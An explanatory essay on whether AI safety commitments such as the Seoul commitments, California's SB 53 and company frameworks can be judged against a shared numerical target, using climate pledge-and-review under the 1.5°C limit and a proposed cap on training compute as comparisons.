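# Shared numerical targets as standards for judging AI commitments

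## What a shared numerical target is, and how AI promises are judged without one

A shared numerical target is one number used to judge the separate promises of several countries or companies, whether they accept it themselves or outsiders hold them to it. The best-known example is in climate policy, where each country writes its own emissions pledge and analysts test the pledges against the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. Governments and companies have made many commitments on artificial intelligence, meaning public promises about what they will or won't do, and some are legally binding. As of December 2026, the main ones contain almost no figure that applies to everyone.

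Suppose, for example, that a company called Alder promises never to run a model with more than a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Its rival Birch makes the same promise with a ceiling of 2 percent. An auditor then finds that Alder's actual risk is 0.08 percent and Birch's is 1.6 percent. Both companies have kept their promises, but Birch's risk is twenty times Alder's. If Alder's risk then rises to 0.15 percent, Alder has broken its promise and Birch has not, even though Birch's risk is still more than ten times as high.

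### Ways to judge a promise

The ordinary way to judge a company's promise is to check the company against its own wording. This requires no agreement among rivals and reveals plain bad faith, but the company being judged wrote the standard. An observer can instead compare the promise with what rivals have promised, which immediately shows that Birch's promise is weak. But this only ranks the companies against each other. If every company had picked 2 percent, the comparison would show no problem.

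A shared target removes that difficulty because no single company chose it. If governments agreed on 0.2 percent per company per year, Alder would meet the target even after its slip, and Birch would miss it by a factor of eight.

Without a shared number, we can judge whether a company kept its promise, but not whether the promise was demanding enough or whether all the promises together suffice. To judge whether Birch promised enough, we need the 0.2 percent to compare with its 2 percent. To judge whether the promises together suffice, we need a figure for the whole industry. If that figure is 0.5 percent a year, the two promised ceilings add up to about 2.1 percent and exceed the target by about 1.6 percentage points.

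Even if each company's risk is acceptable on its own, their combined risk may be too high. If ten companies each have a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2 percent. A numerical target for each company therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how many companies there will be.

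The leading developers accept that the total risk matters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects their statements. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind expects its policy to protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and OpenAI's risk assessment depends partly on what other developers do.

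### Limits, triggers and aspirations

A number in a commitment can be a limit, a trigger, or an aspiration. A limit is a number that the parties bound by it may not exceed. A trigger is a number that parties may cross, but crossing it creates duties such as reporting or stronger safeguards. An aspiration is a number the parties hope to reach but have no duty to. AI documents tend to use "threshold" loosely, so it is easy to mistake a trigger for a limit.

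The clearest trigger in AI law is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, which takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Engineers call each of these a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they must then publish certain information and report serious incidents.

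Quantities this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a 10,000-fold increase, or four orders of magnitude. California's trigger is five times the GPT-4 figure. Growth rates can be expressed the same way. An increase of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year means multiplying by 10^0.2 each year, or growing by about 58 percent.

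Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one people cannot measure. Belfield uses it because a developer knows the size of a training run beforehand. Governments would rather tie scrutiny to dangerous capabilities, but they often learn of those only after training or even after release. The argument depends on more compute continuing to produce more capable models, and Belfield concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken it.

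The main alternative is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets an evaluator compare models. A benchmark is a closer proxy for capability than a compute count, but it can be used only once there is a model to test. Anterola and colleagues rely on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as the best public evidence of multi-step hacking skill, but they warn that success in the simulation is not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime.

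A common limit exists only in proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes SB 27, a bill that legislator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026. It would cap the share of compute used for AI research and development and could add ceilings on the speed of capability gains. The government would adjust the limits over time. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects very good objections to its key provisions.

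Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned to identify the point at which risks from advanced AI would be severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. They set no number and did not commit to agreeing on one. The UK government's press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes the plan more firmly, saying that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. International meetings have since shifted their focus from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank analysis.

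### The Seoul commitments

Companies made a separate set of promises at the same summit, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen firms had agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The commitments are voluntary and mainly require each company to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities or risks will make it add safeguards or stop.

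AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the commitments. Paragraph II requires each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models come to them. The signatory must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. Under paragraph IV, a company will develop and deploy a model further only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds, and in the extreme it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

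This limit is strong on paper, but each signatory sets its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The text also sets no common unit, so a company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but they did not name anyone to do this. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public.

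The frameworks that followed vary widely, as this freedom would suggest. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, compares twelve of them and finds capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative descriptions, arguing that risk assessment methods are still new and that a verbal standard is more flexible.

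Cyberattacks illustrate how hard the comparison is. Anterola and colleagues compare three companies' wording. OpenAI's "High" level describes the ability to remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold describes an outcome, namely enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold, although Anthropic still runs evaluations in that area. Outsiders have no common scale for judging which of the three companies made the most demanding promise.

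Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which a company with weak or uncheckable thresholds can release models faster while claiming to honour much the same commitments as its competitors, who then feel pressure to follow. They propose a common minimum that every company must meet, measured by the same procedure, with each company free to be stricter. The documents clearly show that the thresholds are hard to compare, but the race is a prediction about incentives, and comparing the documents' wording does not establish that it has begun.

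### California's SB 53

California made the voluntary practice a legal requirement with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which are those above the 10^26 compute threshold that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are about five to eight such developers.

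At first sight the statute does contain a common number for danger. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

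- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

The figures define how severe an event must be but not how likely, and the law gives no percentage for "foreseeable and material." A limit on risk would need both a severity and a probability, such as no more than a one in ten thousand chance per year of an incident on that scale. Lawmakers left the probability to the companies. Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

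Under the penalty clause, California's attorney general can likewise seek up to one million dollars per violation from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", omits required reports or makes misleading statements. If Alder and Birch were under this law and had written their ceilings into their frameworks, Alder would be open to a penalty at 0.15 percent, while Birch would not be at 1.6 percent, as long as its reports and statements were complete and honest. A cautious company that writes a strict framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one that writes a loose framework. Either company may later loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

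Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that early rules may entrench ineffective policies while late ones leave society exposed, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends mandatory transparency as the right start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. These are fair arguments against having set a numerical target in 2025, but weaker ones for letting every company report in its own terms, since evidence in a dozen formats is a poor basis for choosing a target later.

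Under SB 53, it is hard to tell even whether a company kept its own promise. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful, saying the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. The statute does protect whistleblowers, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it does not require any agency to audit a framework, so the advocacy group's reading is more accurate on this point.

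Other governments have chosen much the same structure. New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around company frameworks. In the European Union, companies may use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance with the binding AI Act, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Developers who sign the code define their own "systemic risk tiers". These tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do, but the code does not make one company's tier equal to another's.

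By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers, including the 10^26 figure. In making that recommendation, it must consider whether people outside the company could verify the result. The review does not cover the thresholds in the companies' own frameworks.

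## How the climate temperature limit is used to judge separate promises

In climate policy, outsiders can judge every country's promises against a shared temperature limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to keep global warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Countries write their own pledges, known as nationally determined contributions, and the parties examine them together in public, an arrangement called pledge and review.

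Analysts can't compare a national pledge, such as a 40 percent emissions cut, directly with a global temperature limit. They first convert the limit into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit, and then into a path of yearly emissions. They compare that path with the sum of all pledges to find the gap. To rate a single country's pledge, they must also divide the path among countries. These steps rely partly on physics, but nearly every one also requires a choice that can't be made on physical grounds alone.

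### From a temperature to an emissions path

The 1.5°C figure is a political choice with a scientific basis, according to Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London and a lead author of the UN's reports on the emissions gap. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, he writes that small island states championed it first and a broad coalition of countries joined them later. Scientists can estimate the damage at a given temperature (at 1.5°C, Rogelj writes, up to one in seven species face extinction), but governments have to decide how much damage is acceptable.

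Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so peak warming depends mainly on the total that people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, a cap on total emissions. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of emissions at today's level add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Hof and colleagues, 2025) puts the remaining budget at roughly five times the world's 2024 emissions for 1.5°C and 25 times for 2°C. Germanwatch's *What does exceeding the 1.5°C limit mean* (2026) gives four years' worth of emissions for 1.5°C, counting from the start of 2025.

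Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon, so every carbon budget comes with a probability of staying below the temperature limit. Some studies use a 50 percent chance and others 67 percent, as Dekker and colleagues point out. A higher probability requires a smaller budget, so choosing one is a judgment about how much risk of exceeding the limit to accept. Assumptions about methane and other gases also affect the size of the budget, because those gases cause part of the permitted warming.

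Governments can stay within the same carbon budget by cutting emissions early, or by cutting later and relying on future technology to remove carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP's newest path for 1.5°C requires emissions to fall 18 percent below their 2025 level by 2030, 45 percent by 2035 and 69 percent by 2040. It also requires removing and storing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century, about eight years' worth of current emissions. Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon* reports only 12 successful projects so far that capture carbon from the air and store it underground. When modellers assume more removal, today's governments can cut less now and leave more for their successors to do.

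### The gap between the path and the pledges

To add up the pledges, analysts must first express them all in tonnes of emissions. The *CAT rating methodology* (2021), from Climate Action Tracker, a project that rates governments' climate policies, describes the different forms pledges take. Some governments promise to cut emissions relative to a past year, and others relative to a forecast. Some promise to reduce emissions per unit of economic output, which analysts can convert to tonnes only by predicting economic growth. Many poorer countries make two pledges, a weaker one that they will meet with their own resources and a stronger one that depends on foreign support.

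UNEP's October 2026 report gives the figures for a gap calculation in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each greenhouse gas by its warming effect.

- The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.
- The 1.5°C path requires a 45 percent cut by 2035, which leaves 58.4 × 0.55 = 32.1 billion tonnes.
- The pledges, if every government keeps them, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent. At the better end, that leaves 58.4 × 0.85 = 49.6 billion tonnes.
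- The gap is 49.6 − 32.1 = 17.5 billion tonnes.

The pledges amount to between a quarter and a third of the required cut. UNEP puts the gap at 16 billion tonnes, which is somewhat less than its headline percentages imply, and rounding explains only part of the difference. For a path that keeps warming below 2°C, it puts the gap at 6 billion tonnes.

The choice of path affects the gap much more than any error in counting emissions. UNEP's central figure for the required cut is 45 percent, but the scenarios behind it range from 30 to 60 percent. By the same arithmetic, the gap could be from about 9 to 26 billion tonnes. The 2025 total is uncertain by 5.5 billion tonnes either way, which would move the gap by less than 2 billion.

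As with Birch's 2 percent ceiling, a country can keep its promise and still have promised too little. In a thread on the new report, Rogelj (2026) notes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, while those on track have typically set targets much weaker than what they would achieve on current trends.

The size of the gap does not show which countries are responsible for it. Statisticians can attribute emissions to particular countries, and UNEP counts 124 countries whose emissions rose over the past decade and 63 whose emissions fell. But to attribute the gap, statisticians would need to know how much each country ought to have promised.

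### Dividing the path among countries

Suppose two countries can emit only 100 more units of carbon between them. Northland has 100 million people and Southland has 300 million. Northland has already emitted 150 units and Southland 50. Today Northland produces 60 percent of their combined emissions and earns 75 percent of their combined income. Without climate policy, Northland would emit another 180 units and Southland another 120, so together they must avoid emitting 200.

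| Rule for sharing | Northland may emit | Southland may emit |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to current emissions | 60 | 40 |
| Ability to pay (Northland makes 75 percent of the cuts) | 30 | 70 |
| Equal per head, from now on | 25 | 75 |
| Equal per head, counting past emissions | −75 | 175 |

All four rules keep the total at 100. If Northland pledges to emit no more than 40 units, it does better than the first rule requires but fails the other three. Under the last rule, it has already used twice its fair share of all past and future emissions. It would have to stop emitting at once and then remove 75 units from the air or pay for equivalent cuts in Southland.

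The real literature has the same structure. IGSD (2023), a memorandum on fair shares, lists four common principles: responsibility for past emissions, equality, capability or need, and cost effectiveness, which means cutting emissions wherever it is cheapest. Dekker and colleagues found that value choices strongly affect countries' allowances in the short run, while the temperature target and the treatment of other gases matter most later on. Depending on the assumptions, countries would have to transfer between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion to one another in 2030.

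*Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that calculating each country's allowance from its present emissions rewards past inaction. A country that delays cuts has a higher starting point when analysts next update the calculation, so its new allowance is larger than if it had acted sooner. The paper instead applies the fairness rule immediately, even though a country's allowance may then differ sharply from what it emits today.

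In *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021) call effort sharing "an irreducibly normative matter" and criticise influential studies that present their indicators as value-neutral. Pelz (2025) proposes that analysts disclose their choices at each stage, from interpreting the principles to selecting indicators and presenting results. Readers could then see which rule produced the verdict, although disclosure would not settle which rule is right. A common limit on AI training compute would raise the same dispute over how to divide it, because a developer that already uses the most could claim the largest share.

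### How Climate Action Tracker rates a country

Climate Action Tracker, run by the research organisations Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, gives each country one of five ratings, from "critically insufficient" to "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible". Its current guide, *CAT rating methodology*, also links the ratings of individual targets and policies to temperatures. For example, a target is "insufficient" if every country following the same approach would lead to warming of between 2°C and 3°C.

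The tracker uses two standards. The first is a path for emissions inside the country, which the analysts derive from models of how to meet the global limit at the lowest total cost. The second is the country's fair share. *Comparability of effort*, an older Climate Action Tracker guide, explains how the analysts estimate this share without picking a fairness rule. They collect the results of more than 40 studies with different views of fairness, use them to build a range for each country and divide that range into sections.

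The rating then takes several steps, which Climate Action Tracker set out in full when it introduced the present system in 2021:

1. The analysts rate the country's target against the domestic path.
2. They rate what the country promises to do with its own resources against its fair share. For some countries, they combine this with a rating of the money it gives to others.
3. They average these two ratings.
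4. They rate the country's actual policies against whichever yardstick is more favourable to it.
5. They average the results for targets and policies. If a country falls between two categories, it gets the poorer one.

Ethiopia is one of the tracker's own examples from 2021. If we number the categories from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), the target that Ethiopia would meet with foreign support scored 2 against the domestic path. Its fair-share target scored 5, because Ethiopia has emitted little and has limited means, so considerations of fairness placed no limit on its emissions at all. The average is 3.5. Its policies also scored 5 against its fair share, so the overall average is 4.25, and rounding down gives 4, "almost sufficient". (The tracker's own scale may be finer than this, but whole numbers reproduce its verdict.)

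Japan's target scored 4 against the domestic path and 3 against its fair share. Its overall rating was "insufficient", partly because its climate finance was in the lowest category. Which of the two countries ranks higher depends on the standard used, because Japan's target was two categories better than Ethiopia's when judged by the domestic path alone but two categories worse when judged by fair share alone.

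India's rating fell when the tracker changed its method. The tracker had previously rated only targets, and only against fair shares. Indian officials had often cited the country's earlier rating of "2°C compatible" in reply to critics. Down To Earth's *India's climate action highly insufficient* reported that the new system rated the country "highly insufficient". A government in this position can reasonably ask whether its lower rating reflects worse conduct or a stricter test.

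Although the tracker is reluctant to pick a fairness rule, its analysts still make value judgements when they decide which studies belong in the range, where to divide it and how much weight to give fairness against cost. They publish these decisions, so a critic can trace a rating back to the step that produced it. The averaging is harder to defend because it lets a country offset a weak target with good policies, even though both matter and a government controls both.

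### Targets for companies

The Science Based Targets initiative judges companies' emissions targets against the temperature limit. The environmental disclosure body CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF founded it in 2015. The initiative approves a company's proposed target only if it would cut emissions at least as fast as a path derived from the limit.

Under the initiative's 2021 net-zero standard, most companies could set a target of cutting emissions from their own operations and purchased energy by at least 4.2 percent of the starting level each year, or 42 percent in ten years. Companies in some heavy industries could follow a sector path instead. A steelmaker, for instance, would reduce its emissions per tonne of steel to a common figure by mid-century.

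The simple rule is easy to check, but it divides the effort in proportion to current emissions, like the first row of the table above, so a company that has polluted heavily may keep polluting more than a cleaner rival. The rule also doesn't limit total emissions, since new companies can add to them while every approved company cuts its own.

Reported cuts may also be partly due to accounting. Companies can buy renewable energy certificates and report lower emissions from their electricity, even if the purchase adds no wind or solar power. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues examined companies with approved targets in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022). When they excluded the cuts that came from certificates, the companies' combined emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019 no longer fell fast enough for the 1.5°C limit. Even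 a well-derived number is a poor test if a company can change the measured quantity without changing what it is meant to represent.

### Geden's objection

The German political scientist Oliver Geden thinks a temperature is the wrong kind of target. He argued in Project Syndicate in 2016 that a temperature describes the whole Earth system, which no single government controls. No scientific formula can divide the effort fairly, so every government can declare its policies consistent with the limit, and none is accountable if the limit is exceeded. Governments can therefore support an ambitious target in public and do little to meet it. In Geden's view, UN climate targets have served as a substitute for action.

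Geden would replace temperature limits with a target of zero emissions. Under that target, every country's emissions must peak, decline and eventually reach zero, and anyone can see whether they are going up or down. The same test works for a city, an industry or a company, and it makes a new coal plant hard to justify. Geden cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a precedent. It mainly requires countries to phase out harmful chemicals and does not set a target for the state of the ozone layer.

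A target of zero emissions does not specify a date, and total emissions depend on when zero is reached. The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If that falls in a straight line to zero over 25 years, the total is 40 × 25 ÷ 2 = 500 billion tonnes. Over 45 years, it is 900 billion. By UNEP's rule of thumb, the extra 400 billion tonnes would add about 0.2°C of warming. The total also depends on how emissions fall before that date. If they stayed flat for 25 years and then stopped overnight, the total would be 1,000 billion tonnes, twice as much as under the steady decline.

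Analysts use the temperature limit to choose among these possibilities. UNEP uses it to derive a date of about 2050 for net-zero carbon dioxide, the point at which people remove as much as they emit. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) also puts net-zero carbon dioxide at mid-century, and puts net zero for all greenhouse gases in the 2070s at the latest. Without the limit, a government that promised zero by 2090 would pass Geden's test as long as its emissions were falling.

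The zero target also leaves open how to share the effort among countries, such as whether India must reach zero in the same year as Sweden. A distant zero target also allows the evasion that Geden describes. Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways* includes net-zero targets announced in 113 countries. If governments met all their targets, warming would reach about 1.9°C by 2100, compared with 2.7°C under current policies. The tracker leaves net-zero targets out of its overall ratings because it considers near-term action decisive.

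Geden's claim that temperature targets replace action is harder to assess. He expected the Paris pledges to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* reports that projected warming under current policies has fallen from about 3.6°C before the agreement to about 2.7°C, and it credits the agreement with reforms that would not otherwise have happened. But solar and wind power also grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and comparing projections from before and after the agreement cannot separate the effect of that growth from the effect of the agreement.

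Geden is right that a target works better as a test when each actor controls the targeted quantity. This supports deriving zero-emissions targets from the temperature limit and checking governments against them. The limit is still needed, because without it nobody could tell whether a given date for reaching zero emissions was early enough.

### What happened to the standard as warming approached 1.5°C

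The 1.5°C limit refers to an average over decades, so a single hot year does not breach it. Climate Action Tracker puts warming at 1.3°C in 2024 and expects the long-term average to pass 1.5°C around 2030. In October 2026, UNEP concluded that the world could no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning a temporary overshoot of less than 0.1°C.

Governments kept the 1.5°C goal. UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), from the UN's information office for Western Europe, carries a headline calling the goal "no longer viable", but Argus Media reported that UNEP still describes it as the "central benchmark for climate ambition". UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, said that the world must now approach the goal from above, which means that warming would exceed 1.5°C and then fall back to it. On UNEP's new path, there is a 66 percent chance that warming peaks no higher than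 1.7 to 1.8°C, and roughly a 50 percent chance that it is back at 1.5°C by 2100.

UNEP also moved the benchmark for judging pledges from a path in which deep cuts began in 2020 to one in which they began in 2025. This reduced the calculated gap for 2035 from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion, although the pledges were the same.

Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is not progress, since it results only from a worse benchmark. UNEP's new path also requires faster emissions cuts, averaging 5.7 percent a year from 2025, compared with 5.0 percent a year from 2019 on the old path. Climate Action Tracker made a similar change, and calls its new paths "Paris-aligned" to distinguish them from the older "Paris-compatible" ones. It estimates that the five lost years add at least 0.1°C to peak warming and roughly triple cumulative exposure to warming above 1.5°C.

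Some commentators have declared the 1.5°C target dead. In his 2024 article, Rogelj answered that exceeding a safety limit does not make the risks disappear. Governments promised plans that reflect their "highest possible ambition", and that duty does not end when warming passes 1.5°C. If anything, it becomes more important, because every further fraction of a degree does more damage. This is a convincing account of what governments owe, but a weaker defence of 1.5°C as a standard for judging their promises, because a duty to do as much as possible would be the same with any number.

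Climate Analytics, which helps run the tracker, criticised an earlier UNEP report on climate overshoot for barely mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels (*UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'*, 2026). A standard that allows for overshoot can easily become an excuse for delay, especially as it relies on carbon removal that nobody has yet achieved at scale.

If analysts had kept the old path, every new pledge would have failed, because nobody can start cutting emissions in 2020 any more. Analysts could then no longer have used the test to tell a serious pledge from a weak one. But if they reset the path after each failure, governments learn that missing one target makes the next one easier, much as a country that delays gains a larger allowance when analysts start from its current emissions. UNEP partly addressed this by publishing the gap against the old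 path next to the gap against the new one, so that readers can see how much of the change came from moving the benchmark.

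## A common limit on training compute

Outsiders could hold each AI developer directly to a common limit on training compute, because a developer controls how much computation goes into its own models. Such a limit would avoid Geden's objection to temperature targets, which is that no government controls the temperature. No common limit exists, but several people have proposed one. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Cleo Nardo proposed a limit modelled on the 2°C goal, under which the largest training runs would grow by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 58 percent) a year between 2020 and 2050.

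### The 0.2 target

Nardo took the rate from a suggestion by the forecaster Jaime Sevilla and turned it into a ceiling for every year:

log10 f = 24 + 0.2(Y − 2022)

In this formula, Y is the year and f is the largest number of operations that anyone may use to train a single model. The limit is 10^24 in 2022, and its exponent grows by 0.2 each year, so the limit rises a hundredfold every decade. It is 10^24.8, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations in 2026 and 10^25.6, or 4.0 × 10^25, in 2030.

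Nardo fixed the starting point at 1 January 2022, more than a year before writing the proposal. If the ceiling instead started from the largest model on the day governments reached a deal, anyone who wanted a looser limit could get one by stalling. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. A ceiling already in place would rise by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Each year of stalling would therefore loosen the limit by 0.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about three. Robiou du Pont and colleagues found a similar reward for delay in national emissions allowances.

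A base date in the past also has a drawback, as UNEP found with its emissions path from 2020. The longer a deal takes, the further above the ceiling the leading developers will be when it starts. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 79 times the 2026 ceiling, which would not rise to that level until the middle of 2035. Informal estimates for the newest models of 2026 exceed 10^27 operations.

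Because the ceiling rises slowly, a small error in estimating a model's training compute can shift its permitted release date by months. Nardo estimated that GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10^25 operations to train and calculated that OpenAI, which released it in March 2023, would have had to wait until March 2029. Epoch AI now estimates 2.1 × 10^25, which would make that date seven or eight months earlier.

Nardo attached no policy or justification to the number, so that people could support the same target even if they disagreed about how to reach it or why it mattered. Someone who worries about unemployment and someone who worries about extinction could both sign, even if one favoured taxes and the other licences. But the lack of a shared justification also makes the target harder to defend. Governments can argue about 1.5°C by pointing to the damage scientists expect at different temperatures. If a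 government asked for 0.3 orders of magnitude instead of 0.2, the target's supporters would have no common reason to refuse.

One possible rationale, which Nardo offers only as a comparison, is that the ceiling rises slightly faster than hardware improves. Epoch AI's dashboard shows chip performance per dollar growing by 49 percent a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. A developer with a constant budget could therefore use almost all of the permitted growth, and could increase its spending by only about 7 percent a year before reaching the limit. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. Measured in raw operations, the target is therefore close to a freeze on spending per model, which is at least a policy that people could debate on its merits.

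### Adjusting for better algorithms

Nardo's preferred measure is effective compute, which is stricter than a count of raw operations and tracks capability more closely. It counts everything that went into a model since its internal numbers were random, including the training of any earlier model that the developer built on. If a major algorithmic innovation cuts the operations needed to reach a given score by some factor, the developer must multiply the model's total by that factor.

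This adjustment changes the target completely. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is 0.48 orders of magnitude. Effective compute may grow by 0.2, so the change in physical compute has to be:

0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28, and 10^−0.28 ≈ 0.52

The number of operations in the largest training run would have to fall by almost half every year. After four such years, the 2026 ceiling would be 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3^4, or about 7.8 × 10^22 physical operations, and Grok 4's training run would exceed it by a factor of more than 6,000. By 2030 the ceiling would be about 6 × 10^21, only three times Belfield's figure for GPT-2. Nardo's own comparisons, including the date for GPT-4, don't account for algorithms. The proposal also doesn't define a "major" innovation, and if only rare breakthroughs count, the ceiling would be much higher.

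The threefold rate is disputed. It is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly gains of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly gives a range of two- to sixfold.

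Other methods give higher numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines capability scores with training compute and release dates, and gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute with which anyone has yet matched a given capability level. This measures how little compute followers need to catch up. Followers may be able to learn from the leaders' models, so the result need not match the rate at which the leaders improve.

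Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks even threefold is far too high. He estimates that the core learning algorithms have become less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year. This estimate excludes the adoption of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a correction to how developers balance model size against data. He says he has no experience of training language models. He also warns against being reassured by similar numbers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also contains a threefold figure, but for the cost of running models, not training them.

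The table applies four of these rates to Nardo's formula, assuming that each has held every year since 2022.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Permitted change in physical compute per year | Physical ceiling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithms only | 1.3× | +22% | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | −41% | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | −74% | 4.9 × 10^21 |
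| MIRI, catching up | 60× | −97% | 4.9 × 10^17 |

Even without MIRI's figure, the ceiling varies by a factor of about 450, whereas the uncertainty in global greenhouse gas emissions is less than 10 percent. Whoever chose the official rate of algorithmic progress would in practice set the limit.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic progress. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of sixfold cheaper hardware, fivefold better algorithms, 2.5-fold better engineering and eightfold better data. Over seven years, a fivefold gain from algorithms is about 26 percent a year, and at that rate physical compute could keep growing under Nardo's formula. If better data also count, the gain is about 69 percent a year and physical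 compute would have to shrink slightly. Epoch AI thinks that most software progress might come from better data, but Nardo mentions only algorithms in the definition.

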